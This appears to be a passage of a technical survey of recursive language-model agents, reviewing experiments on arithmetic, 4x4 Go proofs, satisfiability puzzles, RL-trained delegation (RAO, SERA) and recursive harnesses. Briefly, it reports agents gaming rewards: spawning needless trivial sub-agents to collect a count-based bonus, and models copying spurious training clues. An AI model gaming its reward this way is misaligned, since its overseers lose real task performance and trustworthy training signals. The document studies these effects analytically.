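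In one of the six versions, every expression has the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a sub-expression with value *z*. In the training data, Y is always chosen so that the answer modulo 10 equals *z*, which means that a model can answer correctly by copying the value of Z from the transcript. For example, if *z* is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is set to 2 to make the answer 3. In the test, Y is drawn without this constraint. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies will answer 3.

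Chain of thought scored 100% on new expressions of the kind it was trained on, but 7.0% when the clue was false. It gave the copied value in 92.7% of the test cases. The recursive learner scored 87.3%. Its root receives only the result of squaring twice, and it cannot recover *z* from that result because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1.

However, isolation did not fully protect the recursive learner from gaps in its training data. In training, the root adds only ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits, one for each value of *z*. A test pair such as 1 and 5 is new at the root, even if the model was trained on that sum in sub-expressions. This may explain some of the missing 12.7%.

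In another version, the model must decide whether a sum is even. The false clue is whether the answer falls on an even or an odd position in the transcript, which is irrelevant to the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues trained only on expressions in which the clue matched the correct answer and tested only on expressions in which it didn't. Chain of thought scored 9.7%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the model was plainly following the clue. The recursive learner, which counts positions separately in each context, scored 99.7%.

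Across all six versions, chain of thought scored at least 99.7% when the clue held and at most 14.7% when it failed. The recursive learner scored between 86.0% and 99.7% when the clue failed. Each score is based on 300 expressions.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the shortcut theorem, since it shows that transformers trained in the ordinary way learn rules that depend on text outside the sub-problem. The mechanism's practical importance is less clear, because clues that agree with the answer in every training example are rare in natural data, and the experiments do not measure how readily models learn to use clues that agree less consistently.

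The tests also cover only shortcuts that isolation can hide. Yang and colleagues tried variants in which the value passed to the root was a one-to-one code for the hidden value, and the recursive learner could then learn the same shortcut. It could also fail in variants where the root's training examples did not determine which child's value to return. The researchers excluded both kinds of variant to test the effect of visibility alone. That is reasonable for testing a mechanism, but it means the near-perfect scores do not estimate how often recursive training avoids shortcuts in general.

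### Go on a four-by-four board

Yang and colleagues used a harder search problem in the paper that formalised call and return. Given a position in Go on a 4×4 board, the model has to prove whether the player to move can force a win. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every legal move leaves the opponent in a winning one. The proof is recursive because the model evaluates the board that results from a move in the same way.

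An exact solver generated the proofs. The proof for a losing position covers every legal move, while the proof for a winning position covers only the first winning move in a fixed order. The model therefore has to recognise the winning move from the board, without search, before the child calls confirm it. This makes a single step in Go considerably harder than adding two digits.

The sub-problems are also more varied. A 4×4 board has 16 points, each empty, black or white, which allows up to 43 million arrangements. The 80,000 short training proofs contain at most about 2.8 million boards, counting repeats. Many boards in a long test proof are probably new to the model, so the invariance theorem gives little direct assurance that the model will generalise to such proofs.

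Yang and colleagues trained the same small transformer, with 3.18 million parameters, on each of three versions of the proofs: recursive, chain-of-thought, and PENCIL. PENCIL, an earlier method by an overlapping team, works in one running text but erases each finished sub-proof and keeps only its result. The baselines had the same training as the recursive model, unlike in many comparisons between recursive and single-agent systems.

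| | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of the proof right, ordinary positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Every token of the proof right, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner, ordinary positions | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner and a valid proof, ordinary positions | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest active context, ordinary positions | 16,356 tokens | 595 tokens | 54 tokens |

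To test longer searches, the models were trained on the 80,000 positions with the shortest proofs and tested on positions from the 20,000 with the longest. The average chain-of-thought transcript grew from 677 tokens to 6,956. The recursive learner's average number of contexts grew about ninefold, from 35 to 316, but each context stayed roughly the same size, going from about 29 tokens to 31. For the recursive learner, the longer searches therefore differ from training mainly in how many boards there are and which boards they are.

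The scoring exaggerates the gap between 38.5% and 1.0%. A proof counts only if the model predicts every token exactly, so a small difference in error rate becomes a large difference in score over hundreds of steps. If mistakes occur independently and at the same rate on each of the 316 boards, 38.5% corresponds to about 3 mistakes per thousand boards and 1.0% to about 15. On that estimate, the recursive learner still has a substantial advantage, making about a fifth as many mistakes.

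The recursive model already had part of that advantage before the searches got longer. All three models trained for the same number of updates, and the recursive one learned faster. On the ordinary test, chain of thought got only 73.4% of proofs fully right, whereas in the expression experiments both models scored almost perfectly below the cap. The Go result therefore reflects both better transfer and better learning of the original task.

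The token-by-token test also prevents the models' errors from affecting later steps. At each step, the evaluation supplies the solver's correct text up to that point, whatever the model predicted earlier. If a child wrongly judges a position to be a loss, its parent still receives the correct verdict, whereas in real use it would receive the wrong one. A score of 38.5% therefore measures how often the model would make no errors when given the correct preceding text at every step. It doesn't measure how errors build up or whether a search can succeed despite them.

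Yang and colleagues also let the models run freely, without that help, on 256 positions of ordinary length, but not on the longer searches. All three models named the right winner at least 96% of the time, but the chain-of-thought model also gave a valid proof in only 81.6% of cases. In roughly one case in seven, it reached the right answer after a faulty search. A correct yes-or-no answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a search procedure.

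### Satisfiability puzzles

The same paper's other experiment is closer to the language models that people actually use, but its comparison is weaker. A satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Here, the problems take the form of short stories. In one, scientists decide whether to join a project, and the conditions include these four:

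- Alice joins or Carol does not.
- Alice does not join or Carol does.
- Alice joins or Carol does.
- Alice does not join or Carol does not.

A recursive search starts by assuming that Alice joins. One condition then requires Carol to join and another forbids it, so this branch returns No. The root next tries leaving Alice out, which leads to the same kind of contradiction, so the puzzle has no solution. In puzzles with more variables, each child fixes one more variable and passes the rest of the search down.

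Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on searches generated by a standard algorithm. The training puzzles were easy (4 to 19 conditions) or medium (20 to 30 conditions), and none had more than 15 variables. On 100 new puzzles at each level, the model answered 98% of the easy ones and 95% of the medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which had 31 to 50 conditions, it answered 64% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

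This is some transfer, but not much. With 100 puzzles, the true rate on the hard level could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%. A model that solved 28% of the puzzles and guessed on the rest would also average 64%. By the same calculation, the model solves about 90% of the medium puzzles, so it loses most of its skill on the hard level.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to carry out the backtracking search on harder formulas. It may have done so for some of them, but the scoring covers only the final yes-or-no answer, and the Go experiment shows that such answers can be misleading.

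One likely reason for the fall is that harder puzzles need longer contexts. Every child receives the whole puzzle and works through the conditions one at a time, so each context grows when the number of conditions rises from 30 to 50. This does not happen in the Go experiment. Some contexts also outgrew the training range in the farthest bin of the expression test, but here the problem affects nearly every instance in the tree. Hard puzzles may also have more variables than any in training, which adds levels to the search. The experiment does not separate the effects of longer contexts and deeper searches.

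This experiment also does not show that recursion was responsible for the good scores. The baselines were much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, prompted with the puzzles but not fine-tuned on the task. The best of them scored 88.0% on easy puzzles, 64.8% on medium ones and 52.9% on hard ones. Qwen2.5-3B might have beaten them by as much if it had been trained on the same searches in one flat transcript. The Go experiment includes that kind of baseline, so its results are better evidence about recursion, even though its model is tiny.

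### Where the splits come from

In all three experiments, the model learned a way of dividing the work that was chosen for it. In an arithmetic expression, the brackets mark the sub-problems, so there is nothing to decide. A satisfiability search can begin with any variable and still reach the right answer, but a bad choice can make the search much longer. The model learned to imitate the algorithm's choices, and the experiment does not test whether it could make better ones.

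Lee and Kim's *Recursion of Thought* (2023) also splits problems in ways chosen in advance. It applies divide and conquer to arithmetic, using what Yang and colleagues describe as fixed recursive patterns.

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) describes a related method that runs two specialised models in a loop, without a stack. One model locates a part of the expression that is ready to solve, and the other replaces that part with its value. The loop then repeats on the shorter expression. In tests on Boolean algebra, recursive arithmetic and propositional logic, this reduced the loss of accuracy at depths greater than those in training. The method probably has its own limit on length, since the locating model presumably needs to read the whole remaining expression.

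Exact solutions also leave out bad splits and wrong answers from children, both of which a working agent will meet. Without examples of bad splits, a model cannot learn from these solutions to recognise when a decomposition is failing. A satisfiability search does include many dead ends, but every child reports its dead end correctly, so a model trained only on such runs has no examples of a parent catching a wrong answer.

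## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning to delegate

When no program can generate perfect recursive runs, researchers can use reinforcement learning. They let a model try its own ways of splitting a task, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that choices leading to high scores become more likely. The agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask for, and cope with child agents that return wrong answers.

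The best evidence of transfer comes from a crafting game, where an agent trained on recipes with four to six levels solves most recipes with seven to nine. On long documents, a recursive agent trained with the same method scores higher than a single agent, but its score falls by nearly half when the documents triple in length.

### One model at every node

Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), developed by Gandhi and colleagues, runs the same model at every node of the execution tree and trains it on every node's attempt. If an agent starts a child to make planks, the child's attempt becomes a separate training example. An agent that practises on items of four to six levels therefore also practises on the shallower items needed to make them, much as Christiano and colleagues required of amplification.

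For each training task, the agent makes eight independent attempts, which produce eight trees. Every node in each tree then receives a reward:

reward = own success + *λ* × (share of its immediate children that succeeded)

Success is a number from 0 to 1. It comes from a verifier if there is one, otherwise from an LLM judge, and if neither is available, from the root's result. The constant *λ* sets the size of the bonus for good delegation.

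With *λ* = 0.4, a node that completes its task after starting three children, two of which succeed, earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. A node that fails although all three of its children succeed earns 0.4. A successful leaf earns 1, with no bonus, because it has no children.

RAO then subtracts a baseline, the average reward of the roots in the other seven trees. If that average is 0.6, the first node gets +0.67, and the update makes its choices more likely. The failed node gets −0.2, so its choices become slightly less likely. Because the baseline leaves out the node's own tree, it doesn't depend on anything the node did. Gandhi and colleagues prove that subtracting it therefore doesn't change the average direction of the update.

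They acknowledge that the baseline is a compromise. A child usually has an easier task than its root, so a child that only crafts one plank gets a lot of credit if its root nearly always fails. Comparing the child with other attempts at the same sub-task would be fairer, but sub-tasks differ from tree to tree, so there are rarely other attempts to compare it with.

RAO's last step is to weight instances by depth so that every level of the tree has the same total weight. Deep levels can hold far more instances than shallow ones and would otherwise dominate the update. In a batch with 128 roots, 512 children and 1,280 grandchildren, each root would count 5 times, each child 1.25 times and each grandchild 0.5 times, giving every level a total weight of 640.

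### Deeper recipes

For the main test, Gandhi and colleagues built TextCraft-Synth, their version of the crafting game with generated recipes. Its items are also invented, so the model cannot rely on memorised facts about Minecraft. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, only on recipes of depth 4 to 6. A verifier checked every node, and they set *λ* to 0 because the untrained model already delegated enough to solve a few tasks.

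| Recipe depth | Single agent, 8K context | Recursive agent, 8K context | Single agent, ample context | Recursive agent, ample context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 4–6 (training range) | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| 7–9 | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |

The comparison is fairer when the context window is large enough for every task. In that setting, the single agent's score drops from 87% on recipes in the training range to 20% on the deepest recipes, while the recursive agent's drops from 98% to 88%.

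The recursive agent's success rate fell about as much as the extra steps alone would explain. On tasks that both agents solved, it took an average of 109 steps within the training range and 694 on the deepest recipes, 6.4 times as many. An agent that gets through 109 steps without a fatal mistake 98% of the time would get through 694 steps about 88% of the time. The same calculation for the single agent gives 56%, well above the actual 20%. This is only a rough check, because the deep recipes that both agents solved were probably among the easier ones. Still, it suggests that the recursive agent's steps stayed about as reliable on deeper recipes, while the single agent's may well have become less reliable.

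Even with 25 tries at each task, the single agent did worse than the recursive agent. It solved 48% of the deepest recipes at least once and took about twice as many steps.

Both agents trained on the same number of root tasks per update, but the recursive agent had many more scored examples to learn from. Each of its attempts at a root task produced a tree of scored attempts, while each single-agent attempt produced only one score. A single agent might also generalise better if it trained on all those sub-tasks as separate, scored tasks. Gandhi and colleagues do not report that comparison, so some of the recursive agent's lead may come from richer feedback in training.

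The agent also had a lot of help splitting the task. Its prompt "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and suggested that children delegate in turn. Looking up an item returned its crafting depth and its recipe, which lists the natural sub-tasks. The instructions gave the number of steps to allow a child per level of depth, and one of their examples was an item of depth 8, deeper than anything in training. The agent mainly had to learn to follow an obvious decomposition reliably, with the right quantities and without running out of steps.

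The test had a higher delegation limit than training, and the agent's delegation trees reached ten levels, four more than training had allowed. Its successful trees were deeper for deeper recipes. Other researchers had struggled to get good results from more than one level. For example, Wang reports in *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) that deeper recursion severely degraded performance in an RLM harness around models not trained for recursion.

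### Longer transcripts

The second benchmark, Oolong-Real, makes tasks harder by lengthening the input. It consists of questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and answering them requires gathering information from the whole text. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens and tested it on longer ones. An LLM judge scored the children, and *λ* was 0.4 to encourage delegation early in training. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

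| Average transcript length | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 55K tokens | 0.351 | 0.454 |
| 118K tokens | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| 175K tokens | 0.129 | 0.249 |

The recursive agent leads at every length, but its score falls by 45% between the shortest and the longest. Its lead grows only from 0.10 at the training length to 0.12 at the longest. These results are much weaker evidence of transfer than the crafting result.

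One likely reason is that longer transcripts make the tree wider instead of deeper. The prompt recommends pieces of about 32,000 characters, which gives around 7 pieces at 55,000 tokens and 22 at 175,000. In nearly all successful runs, the root cut up the text once and gave each piece to a child. Each child's task stays the same size, but the root has to combine three times as many partial answers, and some of its training examples may not have prepared it for that. The results don't show whether the extra failures happen because the root combines answers badly or because there are more children to make mistakes.

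The single agent is also a poor baseline. It trained with a 32,000-token window, too small to hold any of the transcripts, so it learned to search for keywords instead of reading. In the test, its window of 256,000 tokens was large enough for it to read the transcripts in the table, but it had learned not to. Unlike the single agent's prompt, the recursive agent's prompt forbade keyword searches and recommended splitting the text, and the judge had instructions to fail child agents that used such searches. The comparison is therefore between an agent that uses recursion and reads carefully and one that mostly skims.

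Even so, the recursive agent's average of 0.320 beats the 0.291 that the single agent reaches when someone with the answer key picks the best of its 25 attempts.

### Web research

Gandhi and colleagues report that the recursive agent had a success rate of 40% on DeepDive, a set of difficult research questions, compared with 24% for the single agent. The test questions are new but not systematically harder than the training questions, so this result shows that the agent learned to delegate usefully, but not that it generalises to harder tasks. The test also had only 50 questions, so the difference is 20 correct answers against 12, which could be partly due to chance.

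The benchmark is still a useful complement to crafting, because its questions don't come with a recipe for solving them. One question describes a Southeast Asian state, its last ruler and a legend about him, and asks for the year of a film based on the legend. An agent has to identify the state, then the ruler, then the legend and then the film. Only 1.6% of delegations on this benchmark ran in parallel, compared with 83.9% in the crafting game.

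On questions that only the recursive agent answered correctly, its trees reached an average depth of 4, the maximum allowed, compared with 2.9 on questions that both agents got right. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent works harder on harder questions. But a tree can also grow deep because instances pass on nearly the same question without doing any work. The researchers at least anticipated this behaviour, since they instructed the judge to fail it even when the final answer is right.

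When tasks are easy, learning to delegate brings little lasting benefit. In another experiment, agents searched an inbox for a single relevant email. The recursive agent improved faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### How the reward shapes delegation

To see which parts of RAO matter, Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions on the crafting game for 100 updates each. In two versions, every child received the root's reward instead of a reward for its own task.

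| | With depth weighting | Without depth weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each node scored on its own task | 89% | 75% |
| Every node given the root's reward | 79% | 61% |

Training a child on the root's reward penalises a child that made its planks correctly if the root later fails to make the sign, and rewards a child that failed if the root recovers. Scoring each node separately avoids this, but it requires a way to check sub-tasks that the agent has just made up. A program can do that perfectly in the crafting game, but most real tasks need a judge, which can make mistakes.

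In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues based the delegation bonus on the number of children that succeeded rather than the share. At *λ* = 0.4, three successful children then earn a node 1.2, more than the 1 it earns for completing its own task. The agent learned to start large numbers of children on easy, needless sub-tasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 updates. Under the original rule, extra trivial children don't increase the bonus, but a single one still earns it in full, so the rule doesn't measure whether a sub-task was worth delegating.

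Training can also push a model away from delegating. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) describes a model that learns to list subproblems before solving a problem. Unless the researchers required a minimum number of subproblems, the model stopped producing useful ones as training continued and returned to solving the problem directly. An agent trained only on final results may gain too little from delegation to keep doing it, especially early in training, when it delegates badly.

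### Agents that write their own marking criteria

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, start from two weaknesses of RAO. It scores sub-tasks as all-or-nothing, and it doesn't assess whether a sub-task was the right one to create. In their method, SERA, the parent writes a rubric for each child before the child starts, which is a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. Once the child has finished, the same model scores the child's work on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the child's reward. A child that didn't complete its task gets 0.

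Suppose a parent needs a stick but also needs to keep all eight planks in the inventory. It could give "one stick in the inventory" a weight of 0.6 and "eight planks left" a weight of 0.4. A child that makes the stick from one of the planks would score 0.6, whereas it would score 1 if the parent checked only for the stick.

A model that marks its own work could learn to write criteria that are easy to meet. Lyu and colleagues therefore train rubric-writing against an outside check. They copy the state of the game at the moment of delegation, run the same sub-task eight times, and have a verifier or a judge label each attempt a success or a failure. The model gets a higher reward when its rubric scores the successes above the failures by a set margin. They use these labels only to train rubric-writing, and train the child on the rubric score.

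SERA also rewards the act of delegating. If the root task succeeds, each delegation receives a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves beneath it. If the root task fails, delegations receive nothing. In the dark oak sign tree, the root's request for planks covers one of the two leaves, so it receives 0.5 if the root task succeeds. The formula is meant to favour delegations that carry a real share of the work, but a root that passed its entire task to one child would receive the maximum reward of 1, because that delegation would cover every leaf.

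Lyu and colleagues reran RAO and compared it with SERA on TextCraft-Synth, using the same 4-billion-parameter model and again training only on the medium level. They added an "Extreme" level to the test. Results are averages over three runs:

| Level | Single agent, trained | Recursive agent, untrained | RAO | SERA without delegation reward | SERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 74% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
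| Medium (trained) | 33% | 27% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Hard | 0% | 0.5% | 70% | 80% | 79% |
| Extreme | 0% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 6% |

This result supports the main finding of Gandhi and colleagues, since a different team also found strong transfer from medium to hard recipes. It also shows that the gain comes from training, because the untrained model could delegate in the same way and solved almost none of the hard recipes. The single agent's scores of zero are weaker evidence, because the runs had a context of about 10,000 tokens and a limit of 20 steps per agent, which is too little to complete many of these tasks in a single context.

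In the rerun, Lyu and colleagues capped recursion depth at 3 in both training and testing, and RAO still solved 70% of the hard recipes. So a large part of the transfer needs no deeper delegation than the agent had in training. Each instance can work through several recipe levels itself, so the agent can handle a deeper recipe by giving each instance more to do. This works only up to a point, which may be why every method nearly fails on the Extreme level, where a cap of 3 with 20 steps per instance may not allow enough work to finish the recipes. Lyu and colleagues did not raise the cap for the test as Gandhi and colleagues did, so the poor results could reflect the limits of the harness or of what the model learned.

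Rubric training appears to help most on the tasks furthest from training. With untrained rubrics, the agent solved 73% of hard recipes and 4% of extreme ones. Training the rubrics raised these rates to 80% and 12%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge sub-tasks makes the model better at solving them, since it uses the same weights for both. More accurate rewards from better rubrics would explain the gains more directly, but not fully, because adding rubric training to RAO without changing its rewards still raised success on hard recipes from 70% to 77%. On the other benchmark, the same addition made RAO worse.

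In that benchmark, TextWorld-Sync, several agents cook in one kitchen, where they may compete for a knife or have to wait for a door to open. SERA solved 54% of the hard tasks and 23% of the extreme ones, against 20% and 3% for RAO, and here the reward for delegation accounted for much of the improvement. These figures don't measure transfer to harder tasks, because 600 of the 1,500 training tasks were already hard or extreme. The results suggest that how an agent splits its work matters more when the sub-tasks interfere with each other.

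### Systems trained with one level of delegation

In most systems trained to delegate, the root agent can start child agents, but the children can't start their own. Experiments with these systems can show that a model learns to use helpers, but not whether it keeps working as the tree of agents gets deeper.

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to branch off for a sub-task and then fold the branch into a short summary. Unlike the children in RAO, a branch starts with the parent's text in its context, so the parent has less to explain. They found that rewarding only the final result was not enough. The agent filled its main context with work it should have delegated, or finished a sub-task and carried on in the branch without returning, so they added penalties for both behaviours.

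With a 32,000-token window and up to ten branches, the trained folding agent solved 62.0% of a set of web research questions. A single agent with a 327,000-token window, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, solved 54.0%. On software bugs, the folding agent solved 58.0% and the single agent 57.4%. This comparison is fairer than the one on Oolong-Real because the single agent's window could hold as many tokens as the folding agent could use in total. But the research questions for training and testing came from the same collection, so the result measures performance on tasks similar to those in training.

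*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes AsyncThink, which trains one model to act as both an organiser and its workers. The model learns first from example transcripts written by GPT-4o and then from a reward for correct answers, with an extra reward for keeping several workers busy at once. Chi and colleagues capped the extra reward because keeping workers busy is usually easier than answering correctly, the same problem that ruined the child-count bonus in RAO. All the workers in an attempt share one score. After training only on a number puzzle, the model also used its workers on kinds of task it had not trained on. This is some evidence that delegating can carry over to new kinds of task, but not that it carries over to deeper ones.

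Kimi K2.5, a large model from Moonshot AI, learned to direct a swarm of parallel helpers. According to Gandhi and colleagues, its training updated only the root, while an older, fixed version of the model did the sub-tasks. *E³-Orch* (2026) and *DynaFlow* (2026) also train only the root. Fixed helpers make training simpler, because the root doesn't have to adapt to helpers that keep changing. But *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains both roles together, points out that if the updated model later plays both roles, the root has to work with helpers it never practised with. In a deeper tree, every instance between the root and the leaves would have this problem, and would also have to delegate from a position that root-only training never covered.

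### Short training tasks and much longer tests

Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate agent for each benchmark and did not investigate what made the crafting agent generalise. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) address both points with an RLM limited to one level of delegation. They train only the root, and the children rely on the model's existing abilities.

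They hypothesise that a task can be new as a whole even when every call to the model looks familiar. A root that has learned to cut a document into pieces and label each one can do the same with a document eight times as long, provided that neither the root nor any of its children has to read all of it. This is a looser version of the invariance guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved, because the model must be able to handle each prompt reliably but need not have seen the exact text in training.

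Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks, both as a recursive language model (RLM) and without a harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The RLM's score on the long versions rose along with its training score. The model without a harness often learned the short tasks better but improved much less on the long ones. However, it was at a disadvantage on the longest inputs, because its context window had to be stretched beyond its normal size.

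Delegation wasn't always the reason for the improvement. On tasks that a program can solve, such as tracing paths through a graph, a harness that let the model write code but not start children also generalised well. For these tasks, keeping the text out of the model's context was apparently enough. Children were necessary when each piece needed judgement, for instance when the task was to classify thousands of questions by type. On one such task where Zhang and colleagues had correct answers for the pieces, the children were about as accurate in the long tests as in training.

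The model also found shortcuts that nobody had planted. With Pi, a more conventional harness that can start sub-agents, it sometimes learned to read a fixed portion of the data or to write out long lists by hand. Both shortcuts work on short inputs but fail on long ones. So an agent that can delegate may still learn a way of delegating that depends on tasks being as small as those it was trained on.

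The learned strategies carried over to new subjects when the task kept the same structure. For example, a root trained to find documents with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems. Transfer to tasks with a different structure was weak. Across eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, still slightly below the 22.6 it scored without a harness. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 46.1 to 48.5.

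To do better, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 devise a strategy for each benchmark and build artificial practice tasks around it. Fine-tuning on successful runs that followed those strategies raised the stronger model's average to 58.5. This approach has the same limitation as training on exact solutions, because Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, chose how to split the work.

A final experiment tested whether the resulting model, RLM-27B, could combine skills it already had. Zhang and colleagues chained together four tasks from a set on which it averaged 97.5%, with each task available only after the model had solved the previous one. If it had done as well on each task in the chain as on single tasks, it would have completed about 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one root context. A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a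 child lowered this to 47.2%. After fine-tuning on artificial examples of that pattern, the model completed 77.5%.

The original Qwen3.8-27B solved the individual tasks only 57.7% of the time, and the same fine-tuning lowered its completion rate from 19.3% to 9.9%.

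## Experiments with recursive harnesses around models not trained for them

Researchers can easily try recursion on very strong models by prompting an already trained model to delegate, but outsiders don't know what those models were trained on. GPT-5, for example, may have seen many long documents and agent transcripts. These experiments can therefore test models on longer inputs and harder tasks, but not whether a model went beyond a known limit of its training.

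These harnesses let models answer questions about texts far longer than their context windows. Much of the gain seems to come from storing the text outside the context and searching it with code. Recursive calls reliably help mainly when the model must judge nearly every line of the text. Extra levels of recursion have helped some models on some tasks and hurt others.

### One query through an RLM

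Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, a paper they revised in May 2026, give the model a Python interpreter and store the user's whole prompt there as a variable. Suppose the prompt is a list of several thousand quiz questions, and the user asks whether questions about an entity outnumber questions about an abbreviation. "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?" counts as an entity question. A run could go like this:

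1. The harness puts the list in a variable called context. It tells the root how long the list is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The root writes code that prints a few lines, to see the format. The harness shortens whatever the code prints, so the root cannot fill its own window by printing the whole list.
3. The root writes a loop that cuts the list into batches and sends each batch to a model.
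4. The code counts the labels that come back and stores the answer in a variable called Final. The harness returns the value of that variable to the user.

In simplified code, the last two steps might be:

```
labels = []
for batch in cut(context, lines=100):
    labels += llm_query("Label each question by type: " + batch)
Final = compare(labels, "entity", "abbreviation")
```

The root writes the request once, and the loop sends it as many times as needed. In many other harnesses the model has to write every delegation separately, which limits how many it can make. An RLM can also return an answer longer than the model could write in a single output, because the answer comes from a variable.

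The experimenters set a maximum depth, the number of levels of delegation allowed below the root. With a maximum depth of 0, the root can run code but cannot call a model. With a maximum of 1, it can call a plain model that only answers. With a maximum of 2 or more, each of the root's children gets its own interpreter and can make calls of its own. In the GPT-5 experiments, the children run on the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the root is not strictly calling copies of itself.

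### Longer inputs

The main experiments use four tasks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires totals and comparisons over a list like the one above, where almost every line affects the answer. OOLONG-Pairs requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. Scores are percentages, and for OOLONG-Pairs they combine the share of correct pairs that the answer includes with the share of the answer's pairs that are correct.

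| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length (tokens) | 23K–4.2M | 6M–11M | 131K | 32K |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 (code only) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
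| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 (code only) | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The models alone score zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit into their context windows, and some CodeQA inputs don't fit either. The results on these two benchmarks mainly show that the harness gets around a small window. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs provide better evidence because their inputs fit easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. One level of recursion raises GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 56.0 on OOLONG and from almost zero to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs.

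Zhang and colleagues also varied the input length from about 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5 alone reliably found a single phrase in a long text, but its accuracy on OOLONG fell as the text grew, and it fell sooner on OOLONG-Pairs. The RLM, at depth 1, also lost accuracy, but more slowly, and it was more accurate than GPT-5 alone at every length above about 16,000 tokens.

Later tests put the crossover at much greater lengths. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, tested RLMs on OOLONG lists of 1,000 to 4 million tokens and on the roughly 500 questions of LongBench-v2, the collection that CodeQA comes from. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the model did by reading the text in one go. Recursion helped more with code and structured data than with dialogues and ordinary documents, where the answer depends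 on understanding the text as a whole.

### Longer reasoning

LongCoT-mini is a benchmark of problems with many interdependent steps, whose difficulty doesn't come from long inputs. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems, and an RLM built on it solved 50.6%. The RLM did much better in some subjects and much worse in others. The success rate rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic, perhaps because code can carry out much of the solution in those subjects. It fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science.

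When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to decompose the problems, the RLM beat the plain model in every subject, scoring 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science and 65.6% overall. So in those two subjects the model could solve many of the pieces but often divided the problem badly without them. The hints helped with decomposition, as did the exact solutions in the supervised experiments, where a program had already chosen the splits.

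Worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect. On OOLONG, adding example RLM runs greatly improved both GPT-5's first decomposition and its final score, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first decomposition, but runs that began with a good one did better overall.

### Code or recursion?

An RLM changes two things at once, since it moves the text into a variable that code can search and it lets that code call models. The depth-0 version keeps only the first change. Alizadeh and colleagues reran both versions on three of the tasks with the same two models. This table shows how many points the score changed when the harness also allowed calls to a model:

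| | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

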